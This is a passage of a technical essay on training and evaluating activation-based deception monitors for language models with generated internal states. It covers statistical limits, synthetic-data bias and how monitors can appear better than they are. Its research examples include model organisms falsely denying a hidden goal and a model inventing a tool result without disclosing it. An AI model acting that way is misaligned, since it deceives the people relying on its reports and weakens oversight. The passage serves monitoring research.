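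The reconstructor's vectors were useful for identifying which conversation an account described, but hardly useful for checking whether the account was true. The vector for the true account was closer to the activation than the vector for another conversation's account about 80% of the time. Against the false rivals, it was closer only 54% of the time. When Denamganaï paraphrased the true accounts and left the rivals unchanged, this second figure fell to 41%, which is worse than guessing.

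Raw percentages like these can mislead because the wording of the accounts may give away the answer. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with evidence from the wrong conversation to get a floor $A_0$. With $A$ as the score on the right conversation, the gain from the evidence is

$$G = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

A language model that read the verbalizer's explanations scored 0.615. The floor was 0.563, so its gain was $(0.615 - 0.563)/(1 - 0.563)$, or about 12% of the possible improvement. When it read the transcript instead, its gain was 99.7%. The claims were therefore easy to check from the transcript, but the explanations lacked most of the necessary detail.

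The descriptions in this experiment are about what was in a conversation, and they are shorter than the explanations the reconstructor learned from. A better-trained reconstructor might do well on descriptions of intent. Still, a builder should assume that "plans to hide a failed test" and "plans to report a failed test" produce similar states until a test shows otherwise.

Clear separation between near misses would show that the generator responds to the claim that changed, but not that each state has the right label. A generator that consistently swapped "hide" and "report" would separate them equally well, so the builder needs confirmed natural examples to establish which state is which.

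### Comparing with confirmed cases

The most direct evidence would come from comparing generated states with natural states that researchers have confirmed by other means. The builder would collect confirmed examples of intended deception, instructed lying, sincere error and reading about deception, all from similar transcripts. They would then train a classifier to distinguish these categories and apply it to the generated states. A state labelled as intended deception should resemble the confirmed examples of intended deception more than those in any other category.

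*Telling FIBS* shows that activations can contain this kind of distinction even when the text doesn't. Two model organisms denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. With the chain of thought removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and a probe separated the false denials from the honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. The two organisms were fine-tuned differently, so some of the difference could be a trace of that training. This is less likely than in Zolfaghari's experiment, because the probe wasn't trained on these two organisms. The paper also compares false and honest denials from a single organism, which avoids this concern.

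Bazzani and Mossing offer a way to collect cases closer to the failed test. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a necessary tool was broken, and kept the runs in which it invented a result and didn't disclose that. Nobody told the model to lie, so these cases are more natural than instructed deception. But the model could also invent a result because it was confused, so a builder would still need to confirm that it knew what it was doing. The autoencoder's results on this test varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use the test to compare versions of the autoencoder.

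An existing deception probe could serve as the reader if its training data had nothing in common with the generator's, but the builder should recheck its threshold. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code for Apollo's probe set the threshold using scores for individual tokens instead of whole responses. When they corrected this in their replication, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate, compared with the 95–99% that Apollo had reported.

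The number of confirmed cases limits what any such comparison can establish. For example, a reader with a true accuracy of only 86% has about a 1 in 20 chance of correctly classifying all 20 confirmed examples of intended deception in a test set, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. A form of deception that no one has yet observed has no confirmed examples, so the builder has to judge the label from injection, independent readers and near misses alone.

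## Training a monitor on generated states

A probe trained on 100,000 generated deceptive states may be no better than one trained on the generator's training data, even if the states pass every test of realism and meaning. Everything the generator learned about deception came from that data, so anyone building a monitor needs to know what the data contained and whether a probe could have learned the same thing from it directly.

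### What a sample can add

The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that processing data can't add information about whatever the data describe. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) applied it to image generators in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*. Stable Diffusion, which turns text into images, learned from LAION-2B, a very large collection of captioned images. Stable Diffusion's images of aircraft therefore can't contain more information about aircraft than LAION-2B does. To see what the generator contributed, the researchers trained CLIP, an image-recognition model, on either Stable Diffusion images or real images retrieved from LAION-2B for the same classes.

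A linear probe on CLIP's activations identified aircraft models with 64.9% accuracy before this training. Accuracy rose to 68.7% after training on 139,000 generated images and to 82.7% after training on the same number of retrieved images. Retrieved images matched or beat generated ones on all five tasks. Geng and colleagues attribute the generated images' weaker results partly to artefacts such as blur and partly to wrong details.

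The equivalent for a monitor is to search the generator's training text for passages that show the unwanted state, then train the probe on the natural activations from those passages. This may be impossible if someone else trained the generator and kept the data private. The search also can't find combinations of properties that never occurred in the data, and Geng and colleagues suggest that generated examples may have unique value there.

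The inequality limits what a perfect learner could get from the samples. A real probe may use the original data poorly, so generated samples could still help by presenting the same information in a more usable form. They can also introduce an assumption, as in a method described in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) for image systems that have to recognise unfamiliar objects. The method fits a Gaussian to the internal features of each known class, draws unlikely points from it, and trains the system to treat these points as unfamiliar. The points represent a guess about where unfamiliar objects will fall, made without observing any. Generated states contain a similar guess wherever the generator had no deceptive examples to learn from.

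### The Gaussian case

Suppose that positives and negatives both follow normal distributions, with means $m_1$ and $m_0$ and the same covariance matrix $S$. The best linear probe then has the weights

$$w = S^{-1}(m_1 - m_0)$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot whether or not the state is present.

If the builder has 20 labelled positives and each entry has a variance of 1, the estimated mean $\hat{m}_1$ has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$ per entry. A generator that learned from these 20 examples centres its samples on $\hat{m}_1$ instead of the true mean. The average of $N$ samples is therefore off by about

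$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{N}}$$

This is 0.245 for 100 samples and 0.224 for 100,000. More samples remove only the sampling noise, which the builder could have avoided by using $\hat{m}_1$ itself. The large sample also makes the estimate look far more precise than it is. With 100,000 independent real examples, the standard error would be 0.003, about 1/70 of the actual error.

An error of 0.22 per entry is serious because it adds up over thousands of entries. Suppose there are 4,096 independent entries and the two means are four standard deviations apart. A probe that used the true means would have an AUROC of 0.998. With the positive mean estimated from 20 examples, the AUROC is about 0.78, and 100,000 generated samples would not raise it. Eighty more real positives would raise it to about 0.93.

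Steered states have a similar limit. If a builder makes positives by adding $\alpha v$ to honest activations, the two groups have the same covariance $S$ and their means differ by $\alpha v$. The best probe is then $\alpha S^{-1}v$. The builder can calculate this from the steering vector and the honest activations without making any steered states.

### Learning from unlabelled activations

A generator could do better than this if it learned something useful from data other than the 20 positives. The most plentiful data are unlabelled activations, which help estimate $S$. Twenty examples can't determine the covariance matrix of activations with 4,096 entries each, and the matrix estimated from them has no inverse. A million ordinary activations can give a good estimate.

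Correlation between entries can greatly affect how well a probe performs. Suppose two entries each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the class means differ by 1 in the first entry only. A probe that uses only the first entry has an AUROC of 0.76. The best probe has weights proportional to $(1, -0.9)$ and an AUROC of 0.95, because it uses the second entry to cancel variation that the two share.

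This works only if positives vary around their mean as ordinary states do. Even then, the builder can calculate $S$ from the unlabelled activations without training a generator. Tyagi and Heimersheim describe such a probe but leave testing it to future work. A generator is worthwhile here only if it captures structure that a covariance matrix misses, such as separate clusters, and the monitor can use that structure.

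A builder could measure what the unlabelled data contribute by adapting a comparison from medical imaging. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) trains a generator on unlabelled scans and uses labelled scans only to locate each class in the generator's internal space. The baseline is a generator trained directly on the labelled data. The equivalent for activations would be to compare a GLP with a conditional flow. However, the labelled scans include 9,891 positive images, far more than anyone has of confirmed deceptive states.

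### Learning from descriptions of other states

A text-conditioned generator can also learn from labelled examples of other states. The best precedent is *Feature Generating Networks for Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), in which Xian, Lorenz and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise kinds of bird and flower for which they had no images. They used a network to turn images into vectors of 2,048 features, and trained a generator to produce such vectors from descriptions of classes that had images. They then used the generator to produce vectors from descriptions of the missing classes, and trained a classifier on these and real vectors for the other classes.

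The table shows the classifier's percentage accuracy on real test images when it chose among all classes. For "Generated images", another generator made pictures from the descriptions, and the network turned those pictures into features.

| Added to the training data | Birds, missing classes | Birds, other classes | Flowers, missing classes | Flowers, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.8 | 53.8 | 13.3 | 61.6 |
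| Generated images | 23.8 | 48.5 | 39.4 | 64.9 |
| Generated features | 50.3 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 73.8 |

The top row comes from a different kind of classifier, which matches images to descriptions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the generated data. But generated features also helped when Xian and colleagues kept that classifier. Its accuracy at choosing among only the missing classes rose from 54.9% to 61.5% on birds and from 48.5% to 71.2% on flowers.

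This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the baseline had access to the same images and descriptions but made less use of them than the generator did. Part of the benefit came from balancing the training data across classes. Without generated features, classifiers too often assigned images from missing classes to classes they had seen in training.

Training monitors on synthetic conversations, the standard method, resembles generating pictures and running the network on them. Generating features directly worked better than generating pictures in 2017, when image generators often made mistakes in the details that distinguish similar birds. Language models in 2026 write convincing conversations, so synthetic text may compete much better with generated activations than pictures did with generated features.

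The method needs many described classes that share properties with the new one. The generator had real images for 150 kinds of bird, so the description of another kind mostly recombined familiar features. The method worked less well when the descriptions were less informative. When Xian and colleagues described ImageNet classes (a standard set of photographs sorted into categories) only by a vector for each class name, accuracy rose from 5.38% to 10.00% on one set of missing classes and from 2.85% to 3.62% on another. To generate deceptive states this way, a builder would need reliable labels for many related states, such as knowing a fact, withholding it and expecting the user to believe something else. These states are much harder to verify than a bird's species.

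### Combining properties

Suppose the builder has many examples of honest chat, deceptive chat and honest coding, but none of deceptive coding. If deception shifts the activation by the same amount in both settings, the missing mean is

$$m_{\text{deceptive coding}} = m_{\text{deceptive chat}} + m_{\text{honest coding}} - m_{\text{honest chat}}$$

With 1,000 examples of each available state, this estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{3/1000} \approx 0.055$ per entry. It is better than an average of 20 real examples of deceptive coding if the true mean differs from the sum by less than about 0.22 per entry.

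*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that, in image models, one set of linear probes can recognise each property in every combination only if the properties add up as vectors and the vectors for different properties are at right angles. Deception may not meet this condition, because single probes handle different kinds of deception poorly.

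Shi and colleagues merge several requirements into one text condition, so UniSteer could in principle learn combinations of properties that aren't simple sums. But it would have to learn how properties interact from pairs that occur together in its training data. If the combinations are simple sums, the builder can use the equation above and doesn't need a generator.

### A copy of the generator

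A generator that produces states for a given label is already a classifier. If it assigns the probability density $p(h \mid c)$ to an activation $h$ under the label $c$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(c \mid h) = \frac{p(h \mid c)\,p(c)}{\sum_{c'} p(h \mid c')\,p(c')}$$

UniSteer's classification by reconstruction error is a rougher version of this. A probe trained on UniSteer's samples would learn roughly the same division between labels, including any mistakes in it. *Fake it till you make it* (2022) describes an image classifier trained this way as "essentially derived from" the generator, and compares the process to knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another.

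*Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019) tests several generators on small photographs in ten classes. One of them, PixelCNN, can calculate the probability of an image exactly, so it can also be used directly as a classifier. It reached 60.05% accuracy that way, while a separate classifier trained on its samples reached 64.02%. A classifier trained on generated samples can therefore be slightly more accurate than the generator itself, but the same kind of classifier reached 92.58% when trained on real photographs. *Generating Visual Representations for Zero-Shot Classification* (2017) notes that classifiers trained to predict labels directly usually beat classification by a generative model, provided that the training data reliably represent the target. Samples from a flawed generator don't reliably represent it.

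A copy may still be worth having because it needs less compute. To classify one activation, UniSteer runs its flow through several steps for every label, while a linear probe needs only one multiplication per entry of the activation. The probe could therefore run on every token of live traffic, where the flow would take too much compute. However, it is unlikely to catch states that UniSteer misclassifies.

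To find out whether a probe is only a copy, the builder can compare three classifiers on the same natural test cases:

- UniSteer's own reconstruction method
- A linear probe trained on UniSteer's samples
- A linear probe trained on the labelled natural activations that UniSteer learned from

If the probe trained on samples has about the same accuracy as UniSteer and misses the same cases, it is probably a copy of UniSteer. If the probe trained on natural activations does as well as either, the generator adds nothing to detection. When Shi and colleagues evaluated UniSteer as a classifier, they didn't include a linear probe trained by logistic regression or train any probe on UniSteer's samples.

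A builder can also use a generator's internal units as inputs to a probe, without drawing samples from the generator. Luo and colleagues did this by feeding natural activations to their GLP. On 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, probes that read a single unit did better with the GLP's units than with the Llama model's own neurons or a sparse autoencoder's features. Results improved with more GLP training compute. Luo and colleagues argue that such a model is valuable for its trained network rather than its samples. These units could help a probe trained on a few real positives, and nobody would need to check whether a generated state is labeled correctly.

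### Lessons from generated images

Ravuri and Vinyals also gave researchers a standard test of whether generated data are good enough for training. They replaced all of ImageNet's training images with generated ones, trained a classifier, and tested it on real images. They called its accuracy the classification accuracy score.

A classifier trained on real images reached 73.09% accuracy. Training on images from BigGAN-deep, one of the best generators of 2019, gave 42.65%, and images from VQ-VAE-2, another generator, gave 54.83%. VQ-VAE-2 did better even though its images had a Fréchet distance of 38 from real images, compared with 12 for BigGAN-deep. A builder therefore can't assume that the generator with the lower Fréchet distance will produce the better training data. The overall distance also didn't show that a classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images would recognise none of the real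 hot-air balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas.

Too little variety was especially harmful when generated images replaced the real ones. BigGAN-deep has a setting that makes images look better but more alike, and accuracy fell to 5.11% at its most restrictive value. When Ravuri and Vinyals instead added generated images to the real ones, the less varied images worked best, but they improved accuracy by at most about 0.2%. Most other generated images reduced it.

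Generators improved quickly after that. Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (*Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, 2023) fine-tuned Google's text-to-image model Imagen on ImageNet. A classifier trained only on its images reached 64.96% accuracy at the resolution Ravuri and Vinyals had used and 69.24% at a higher one. Adding the images to the real training set improved several strong classifiers. Earlier studies that used Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning had found no such improvement.

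This success depended on fine-tuning on 1.28 million labelled real images, and a builder with 20 deceptive states has far less data. The sampling settings are easier to carry over. Azizi and colleagues got the best training data with guidance weights of 1.25 at low resolution and 1.0 at higher ones, where 1 means no exaggeration of the text condition. They suspect that the high weights normally used with Imagen reduce variety. UniSteer's steering experiments used weights between 5 and 70, so a builder who wants training data should probably start much lower.

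Other generators of that period also produced limited variety. *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets* (2023) reports that generated images cluster around the most typical examples in a classifier's feature space. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) reviews studies that combined real and generated images and notes that too large a share of generated images makes classifiers worse.

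### How much weight to give generated data

The Gaussian case helps explain why a little generated data can help while a lot can hurt. Suppose that the builder has $n$ real positives and a generator that learned from other data. Its mean is wrong by $b$ in each entry, and the builder draws enough samples to make sampling noise negligible. If the combined estimate gives the generated mean a weight of $a$, its squared error per entry is

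$$\frac{(1-a)^2}{n} + a^2b^2$$

The best weight is

$$a = \frac{1/b^2}{n + 1/b^2}$$

The generated data are then worth $1/b^2$ real examples, no matter how many samples the builder draws. With $b = 0.3$, that is about 11. Adding the generated data to 20 real positives, at their best weight of 0.36, reduces the error from 0.22 to 0.18. With 200 real positives, the improvement is negligible.

If the builder pools 20 real positives with 100,000 generated ones without weighting them, the real examples have almost no influence, and the error is 0.30, which is worse than using the real examples alone. If the generator learned only from those same 20 positives, the generated examples have the same error as the real ones, and no weighting of the two sets reduces it.

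Tyagi and Heimersheim saw a similar pattern with their synthetic spam emails. Adding many synthetic positives did the most harm to probes that compare an activation with the average of each class, probably because a large, uniform set pulls the positive class's average towards itself. Ordinary linear probes improved moderately before the benefit tapered off. Probes that use a sparse autoencoder's features kept improving even with 20 times as many positives. The best amount of generated data may therefore depend on the monitor's design, so it is worth tuning separately for each monitor.

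### A protocol for a direct test

No published experiment appears to have trained an activation monitor on states sampled from a generative model and then tested it on natural states. Results on images are encouraging for generated features, but discouraging when the generator has few real examples to learn from. It's unclear which case is closer to detecting deception. An academic group could run this experiment on activation monitors with existing tools.

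An experiment should begin with a state that has thousands of confirmed natural examples, such as a model's internal state when its reply contradicts a supplied document. The researchers would give the probe and the generator only 20 of these examples and keep the rest for testing. If they conditioned the generator on a description of this state, they would also have to remove examples with the same or an equivalent label from the generator's training data.

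Every arm of the experiment would use the same 20 positives, the same large set of natural negatives and the same type of probe.

| Arm | Added positives | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | None | What the 20 examples can do alone |
| Synthetic text | Natural activations on conversations that a language model wrote from the same description | Whether the standard recipe is enough |
| Simple noise | The real positives plus Gaussian noise with the covariance of ordinary activations | Whether variation around the known positives is enough |
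| Generated states | Samples for the same description | Whether the generator adds anything more |

If generated states beat the real examples alone but not simple noise, the generator has probably contributed little beyond the covariance. If they lose to synthetic text, the builder should write more conversations, and Checkervarty's results suggest that these should be of new kinds. If the generator's training data are available, a fifth arm should use natural activations retrieved from them. The researchers should also report how well the generator classifies the test cases by itself.

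The researchers should also add generated negatives to the generated arm, so that its probe doesn't just learn to recognise generated states. They should add natural negatives to the other arms to keep the totals equal.

Researchers should test only on natural cases held out from both the generator and the probe. They should keep transcripts from the same source or scenario together when they split the data, so that a near-copy of a training example can't end up in the test set. They should set the threshold on a separate set of natural negatives and report recall at a 1% false positive rate as well as AUROC. A recall of 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points with 200 test positives and 1.1 points with 2,000.

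The choice of 20 positives can matter more than the method, so one run isn't enough. Tyagi and Heimersheim used ten random seeds in their main experiments, and Checkervarty drew eight samples at each size. Here, each seed should select a new set of 20 and give it to every arm, so that the researchers can compare the arms within each seed. If the difference in recall between two arms has a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds, ten seeds give a standard error of about 3 points. A 3-point gain would then be inconclusive, and the researchers would need about 44 seeds for it to be two standard errors above zero. They should also retrain the generator for some of the seeds, because a single generator that happened to turn out well could favour its arm in every comparison.

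The researchers also need to decide in advance when to stop adding data. Checkervarty counts a probe as saturated once no further doubling of the data raises AUROC by more than 0.01. The same rule would work here if applied to AUROC averaged over seeds on natural development cases. The gains in Checkervarty's experiments had standard errors of 0.005 to 0.01, so the stopping point can easily be off by one doubling. Every arm should get the same number of attempts at choosing a layer, a weight for the added data and other settings. Otherwise the generated arm could score higher just because it had more attempts.

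After this first experiment, the researchers can repeat it on deception with the same settings. They may have only a few confirmed cases of deception for training and perhaps 20 for testing, so each test case changes recall by 5 percentage points. Tyagi and Heimersheim also fixed their settings in advance, because someone building a monitor from a handful of positives can't spare any for tuning.

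## Estimating a monitor's error rates with generated states

A test on 20 confirmed cases of deception gives only a rough estimate of a monitor's recall. Thousands of generated positives would make the estimate much more precise, but it could still be wrong if they differ from real cases. Such differences matter more in testing than in training, because a monitor trained on biased data can still be accurate.

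Suppose that a single number separates deceptive activations from honest ones. Honest activations are normally distributed around 0 and deceptive ones around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, but the generator places its deceptive states around 4. This does no harm in training, because a probe still learns that higher values mean deception and the builder sets the threshold on natural honest activations. For a 1% false positive rate, the threshold is 2.33, and the monitor catches 75% of natural deceptive states. It catches 95% of the generated ones, so a test on generated states would overstate its detection rate by 20 percentage points.

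Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for synthetic data in general in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* Someone who adds synthetic data to a training set can check on real data whether the model improved, but someone who uses it to estimate an unknown quantity can't check the estimate this way. The paper also describes a circular dependency. People turn to synthetic data because they lack real data from the situation they care about, but without that real data they can't tell whether the synthetic data helped. A real test set solves this problem, and it may need only hundreds of cases where training would need thousands.

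Nobody appears to have estimated an activation monitor's error rates with states sampled from a generative model. The closest evidence comes from other synthetic data, mostly medical, census and survey records, so applying it to monitors is an inference.

### Wrong labels and easy positives

Suppose that a share $v$ of the generated positives really carry the property in their description. The monitor flags a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest. Its measured recall is then

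$$\hat{r} = v r + (1 - v) f$$

With $v = 0.7$, $r = 0.95$ and $f = 0.01$, this gives $0.665 + 0.003$, or about 0.67. A builder who mistook 0.67 for the monitor's true detection rate might reject the monitor, even though it catches 95% of the states it is meant to catch.

A builder who knew $v$ and $f$ could solve the formula for $r$, but the answer is very sensitive to $v$. A measured recall of 67% implies a true recall of 95% if $v$ is 0.7 and 83% if it is 0.8. If $v$ were 0.6, the true recall would have to exceed 100%. Tests of whether states match their description are unlikely to determine $v$ precisely enough to correct the measured recall.

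The value of 0.01 for $f$ is also optimistic, because it is the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, and mislabelled positives are often near misses, such as a model told to play a liar. A monitor that mostly responds to the topic of deception might catch 60% of intended deception and flag 90% of the near misses. Its measured recall would be $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.69$, slightly higher than that of the much better monitor above, so wrong labels can reverse the ranking of two monitors as well as lower their measured recall.

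A generator can also make a monitor's recall seem higher than it is. In the formula, $r$ is the recall on generated states that have the right property, and these may be easier to detect than natural ones. Suppose that half of all natural deceptive states are typical and the monitor catches 95% of them, while the other half are unusual and it catches 25%. Its true recall is 60%. If the generator produces only typical states, the measured recall is 95% even when every label is correct. Current methods may well overestimate recall in this way, because a reconstructor returns something close to an average state for each description, and strong guidance exaggerates the described property.

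Drawing more samples narrows the confidence interval without correcting the error in the estimate. With 2,000 generated positives, the 95% confidence interval around a measured recall of 95% runs from about 94% to 96%, far from the true 60%. Similarly, in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023) found that statistical analyses underestimated the standard error when they treated synthetic records as real, and that an existing correction factor did not solve this for deep generative models.

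The errors from wrong labels and easy positives can also cancel out. If the generator makes only typical states and 30% of them have the wrong label, the measured recall is 67% again, close to the true 60%. So a generated test that agrees with natural cases once could be right by luck.

### What thirty natural positives add

Suppose the builder has 30 confirmed natural positives and the monitor catches 18 of them. The estimated recall is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 42% to 75% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). This interval is too wide to show whether the monitor is good enough, but it rules out a recall of 95%, so 30 natural cases can reveal an error that 2,000 generated ones would not. If the true recall were 95%, the chance of catching 18 or fewer would be about one in 100 million.

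The interval assumes that the 30 cases are a fair sample, although confirmed cases are probably easier to detect than most.

A generator can sometimes give a better estimate than the few real cases alone. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues, 2023) makes the best argument for this, using tables of records about people. Its method, 3S Testing, trains a generator on the real test set and uses it to produce extra records for small groups. These records add no new observations, but they can reduce noise because the generator applies relationships learned from the whole test set to the small group. For groups defined by two features, such as young women, the average error in estimated accuracy fell from 20.3 to 11.9 percentage points.

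The method also predicted how well classifiers trained on American prostate cancer patients would do on British ones, using only the distribution of a few features among the British patients. Its predictions were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 25.8 for estimates from the American test data, and it ranked the classifiers correctly.

These results depended heavily on the generator. In a comparison of three generators, the best one's estimate for the largest group was off by 0.3 percentage points, and another's was off by 16. The best one was still off by 18 points for a group that made up 9% of the data. For groups with fewer than ten real records, the uncertainty intervals spanned 10 to 20 points, and the paper recommends collecting more data instead of generating it.

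Deceptive states resemble one of these small groups, but activations are a harder case because each has thousands of entries and its label may be in doubt. The census records in one of the datasets each have 13 attributes and a known outcome.

### Testing on the generator that trained the monitor

Van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023) showed in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors* that synthetic test sets can make a classifier look better than it is. They trained a classifier on data from a generator and tested it on more data from the same generator. Averaged over five datasets, it scored 0.841 on the generated test data and 0.738 on real data. The classifier had learned the generator's mistakes, which were also in the generated test data.

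The generated tests also ranked classifiers incorrectly. On real records from an American cancer registry, logistic regression ranked first of seven kinds of classifier, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, ranked fourth. On generated data, the two swapped places. More complex classifiers generally ranked higher on generated data because they were better at copying the generator.

Testing each classifier on data from other generators restored the correct ranking of all seven classifiers, even with only five generators. The researchers had trained each generator separately on the same real data, so the generators were unlikely to make all the same mistakes. On average, the new scores were slightly too low instead of much too high. But generators of the same type can still share errors, which the paper leaves to future research.

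The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible because the classifiers in the favourable experiments had not been trained on output from the generator used to test them. A builder should therefore never test a probe on states from the generator that produced its training data. A monitor trained on natural activations is better suited to this kind of test, especially if several generators built in different ways give similar results.

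### Correcting a generated estimate

Using the 30 confirmed natural cases to correct the result on generated states doesn't improve the recall estimate. Recall is 95% on the generated set and 60% on the natural cases, so the estimated bias is 35 percentage points. Subtracting this bias from 95% returns the natural estimate of 60%, with the same uncertainty. A correction helps only if the builder can measure the generator's bias more precisely than the recall itself.

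Prediction-powered inference does this by making a prediction about each real case. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, use it to estimate a classifier's accuracy from $n$ labelled inputs and a much larger number $N$ of unlabelled ones. For each input, a model predicts the probability that the classifier is right. The estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j^u + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(c_i - \lambda p_i\right)$$

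Here $p_j^u$ and $p_i$ are the predictions for unlabelled and labelled inputs, $c_i$ is 1 if the classifier is right on labelled input $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the predictions. The second sum removes any bias in the predictions, so the estimate is correct on average for any fixed $\lambda$. If the predictions are good, $c_i - \lambda p_i$ varies less than $c_i$, and the estimate is more precise. On ImageNet, the gain was equivalent to about 50% more labelled images.

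This method uses real inputs and synthetic labels. The equivalent for a monitor would be to run it on natural traffic and have a language model guess which conversations are deceptive. A state generated from a description isn't a prediction about any particular natural state, so the builder can't compare the two case by case.

Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, link synthetic texts to real ones by generating each synthetic text from one real text. Results on the two texts therefore tend to be correlated, and the labelled pairs show how strongly. If the synthetic texts are uninformative, including them does not make the estimate worse, at least in large samples.

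A builder could make each generated state from one natural activation. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the monitor's results on natural states and on their generated partners. With a very large pool of unlabelled pairs, the standard control-variate correction multiplies the variance of the error-rate estimate by $1 - \rho^2$. An estimate from 30 labelled cases would then be about as precise as an uncorrected estimate from 83 cases at $\rho = 0.8$, or from 33 at $\rho = 0.3$.

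However, both methods reduce the number of cases that need labels but still require many natural cases. They suit a state that is common in traffic but takes effort to label. For a rare state, the builder lacks natural positives. With a thousand more of them, the builder could run the monitor on those directly and would not need generated partners.

### Borrowing the error from other states

When there are no natural positives at all, a conclusion about real recall needs some assumption that connects generated states to natural ones. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, assume that the gap between real and synthetic results is similar to the gaps on earlier tasks. They calculate the usual interval $[\tilde{L}, \tilde{U}]$ from the synthetic data, and then widen it by $\hat{\Delta}$, a high quantile of the earlier gaps:

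$$[\tilde{L} - \hat{\Delta},\ \tilde{U} + \hat{\Delta}]$$

For example, a builder could compare a monitor's recall on generated and natural examples of nine states that have plenty of natural examples, such as sycophancy or contradicting a supplied document. Suppose the largest gap is 20 percentage points. If the deceptive state is exchangeable with the other nine, each of the ten is equally likely to have the largest gap, so the deceptive state's gap has at most a one in ten chance of exceeding 20 points. If the generated deceptive states give a 95% interval of 78–82% for recall, widening it by 20 points in each direction and capping it at 100% gives 58–100%. This interval contains the true recall with at least 85% probability, ignoring errors in measuring the nine gaps.

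Tan and Zrnic tested the method on a GPT model's simulated answers to an American opinion survey. Intervals computed as if the answers were real were too narrow and missed the true averages. The widened intervals, based on 33 results from the previous survey, contained the true averages at the intended rate of 85%. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) instead uses past tasks to decide how many synthetic samples to add to a small real sample and how much weight to give them.

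The exchangeability assumption is hard to defend for deception. The builder can measure the gap on the other nine states because they are common and fairly easy to label. Intended deception is rare and hard to confirm, and its gap could easily be larger than any of those nine. Tan and Zrnic show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the assumption fails, but the builder would still have to judge how badly it fails.

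Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, derive bounds on a classifier's error from a few real cases and many synthetic ones. They divide the space of cases into small areas around the real ones and compare the classifier's losses on real and synthetic cases within each area. They use the generator to estimate how common each area is, on the grounds that a good generator comes close to the real distribution. For rare states, it is doubtful that the generator does.

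### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the generator

Builders who have some natural positives can limit the errors a bad generator causes. GESPI, the method in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025), combines three runs of an ordinary statistical test. It accepts a claim if the real data support it at the usual error level. It also accepts the claim if the pooled real and synthetic data support it at that level and the real data alone support it at a slightly looser one.

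Suppose the builder wants to show that the monitor's recall is above 45%, and chooses 10% in advance as the looser significance level. The monitor catches 18 of 30 natural positives, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.07. This is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. After the builder adds 2,000 generated positives with a measured recall of 95%, the pooled result is easily significant at 5%, so GESPI accepts the claim. The chance of accepting a false claim is at most 10%, however bad the generator is.

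The benefit is small by design. Even if the generated states always supported the claim, the procedure would amount to testing the natural cases at the 10% level. The builder's conclusions still depend almost entirely on the 30 natural positives.

### Planted signals

A builder can avoid doubtful labels by adding a known vector to an activation and checking whether a monitor can detect it. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, did this with Qwen3-14B. They chose a random vector $z$ of length 1 and either added it to the residual stream or subtracted it, two thirds of the way through the layers, at the token containing the model's answer:

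$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\lambda z, \qquad \alpha \in \{-1, 1\}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength, and $\alpha$ is a sign drawn at random for each example. Each monitor was a set of small trainable adapters inside the same model. The adapters switched on only after the answer, read the results of the earlier computation and reported whether $\alpha$ was positive. The trained monitors successfully identified the sign, although the text contained no clue to it and a monitor without access to the activations could only have guessed.

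The experiment shows that these monitors can read a planted signal. It does not show that they can detect deception, because the vector had no meaning and Oldfield and colleagues had trained the monitors to recognise that exact vector. In their other experiments, monitors of the same design predicted whether a hint or an injected instruction had changed the model's answer. Monitors that read the original run beat the best alternative, which read a new run on an altered transcript, by at most 0.014 AUROC. A monitor may therefore read information found only in the activations and still gain little from it on a realistic task.

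Adding a random vector should barely change the score of a deception monitor that is already in use. For a linear probe with weights $w$, adding $\lambda z$ changes the pre-sigmoid score by exactly $\lambda\, w \cdot z$. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about ±1/64 with $w$. Adding a vector that points along $w$ would raise the score, but this is true of any linear probe, including one that detects mentions of money.

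Planted signals are more useful for testing the parts of the monitoring system around the probe. They can show how much of a signal at one token remains after the monitor combines its scores over a long reply. They can also reveal whether the monitor reads the wrong layer or loses activations under heavy traffic.

### Comparisons that can survive a biased test set

Generated states are better suited to comparisons than to absolute error rates, because some of the bias can cancel. When two monitors, A and B, run on the same generated positives, the difference in measured recall is

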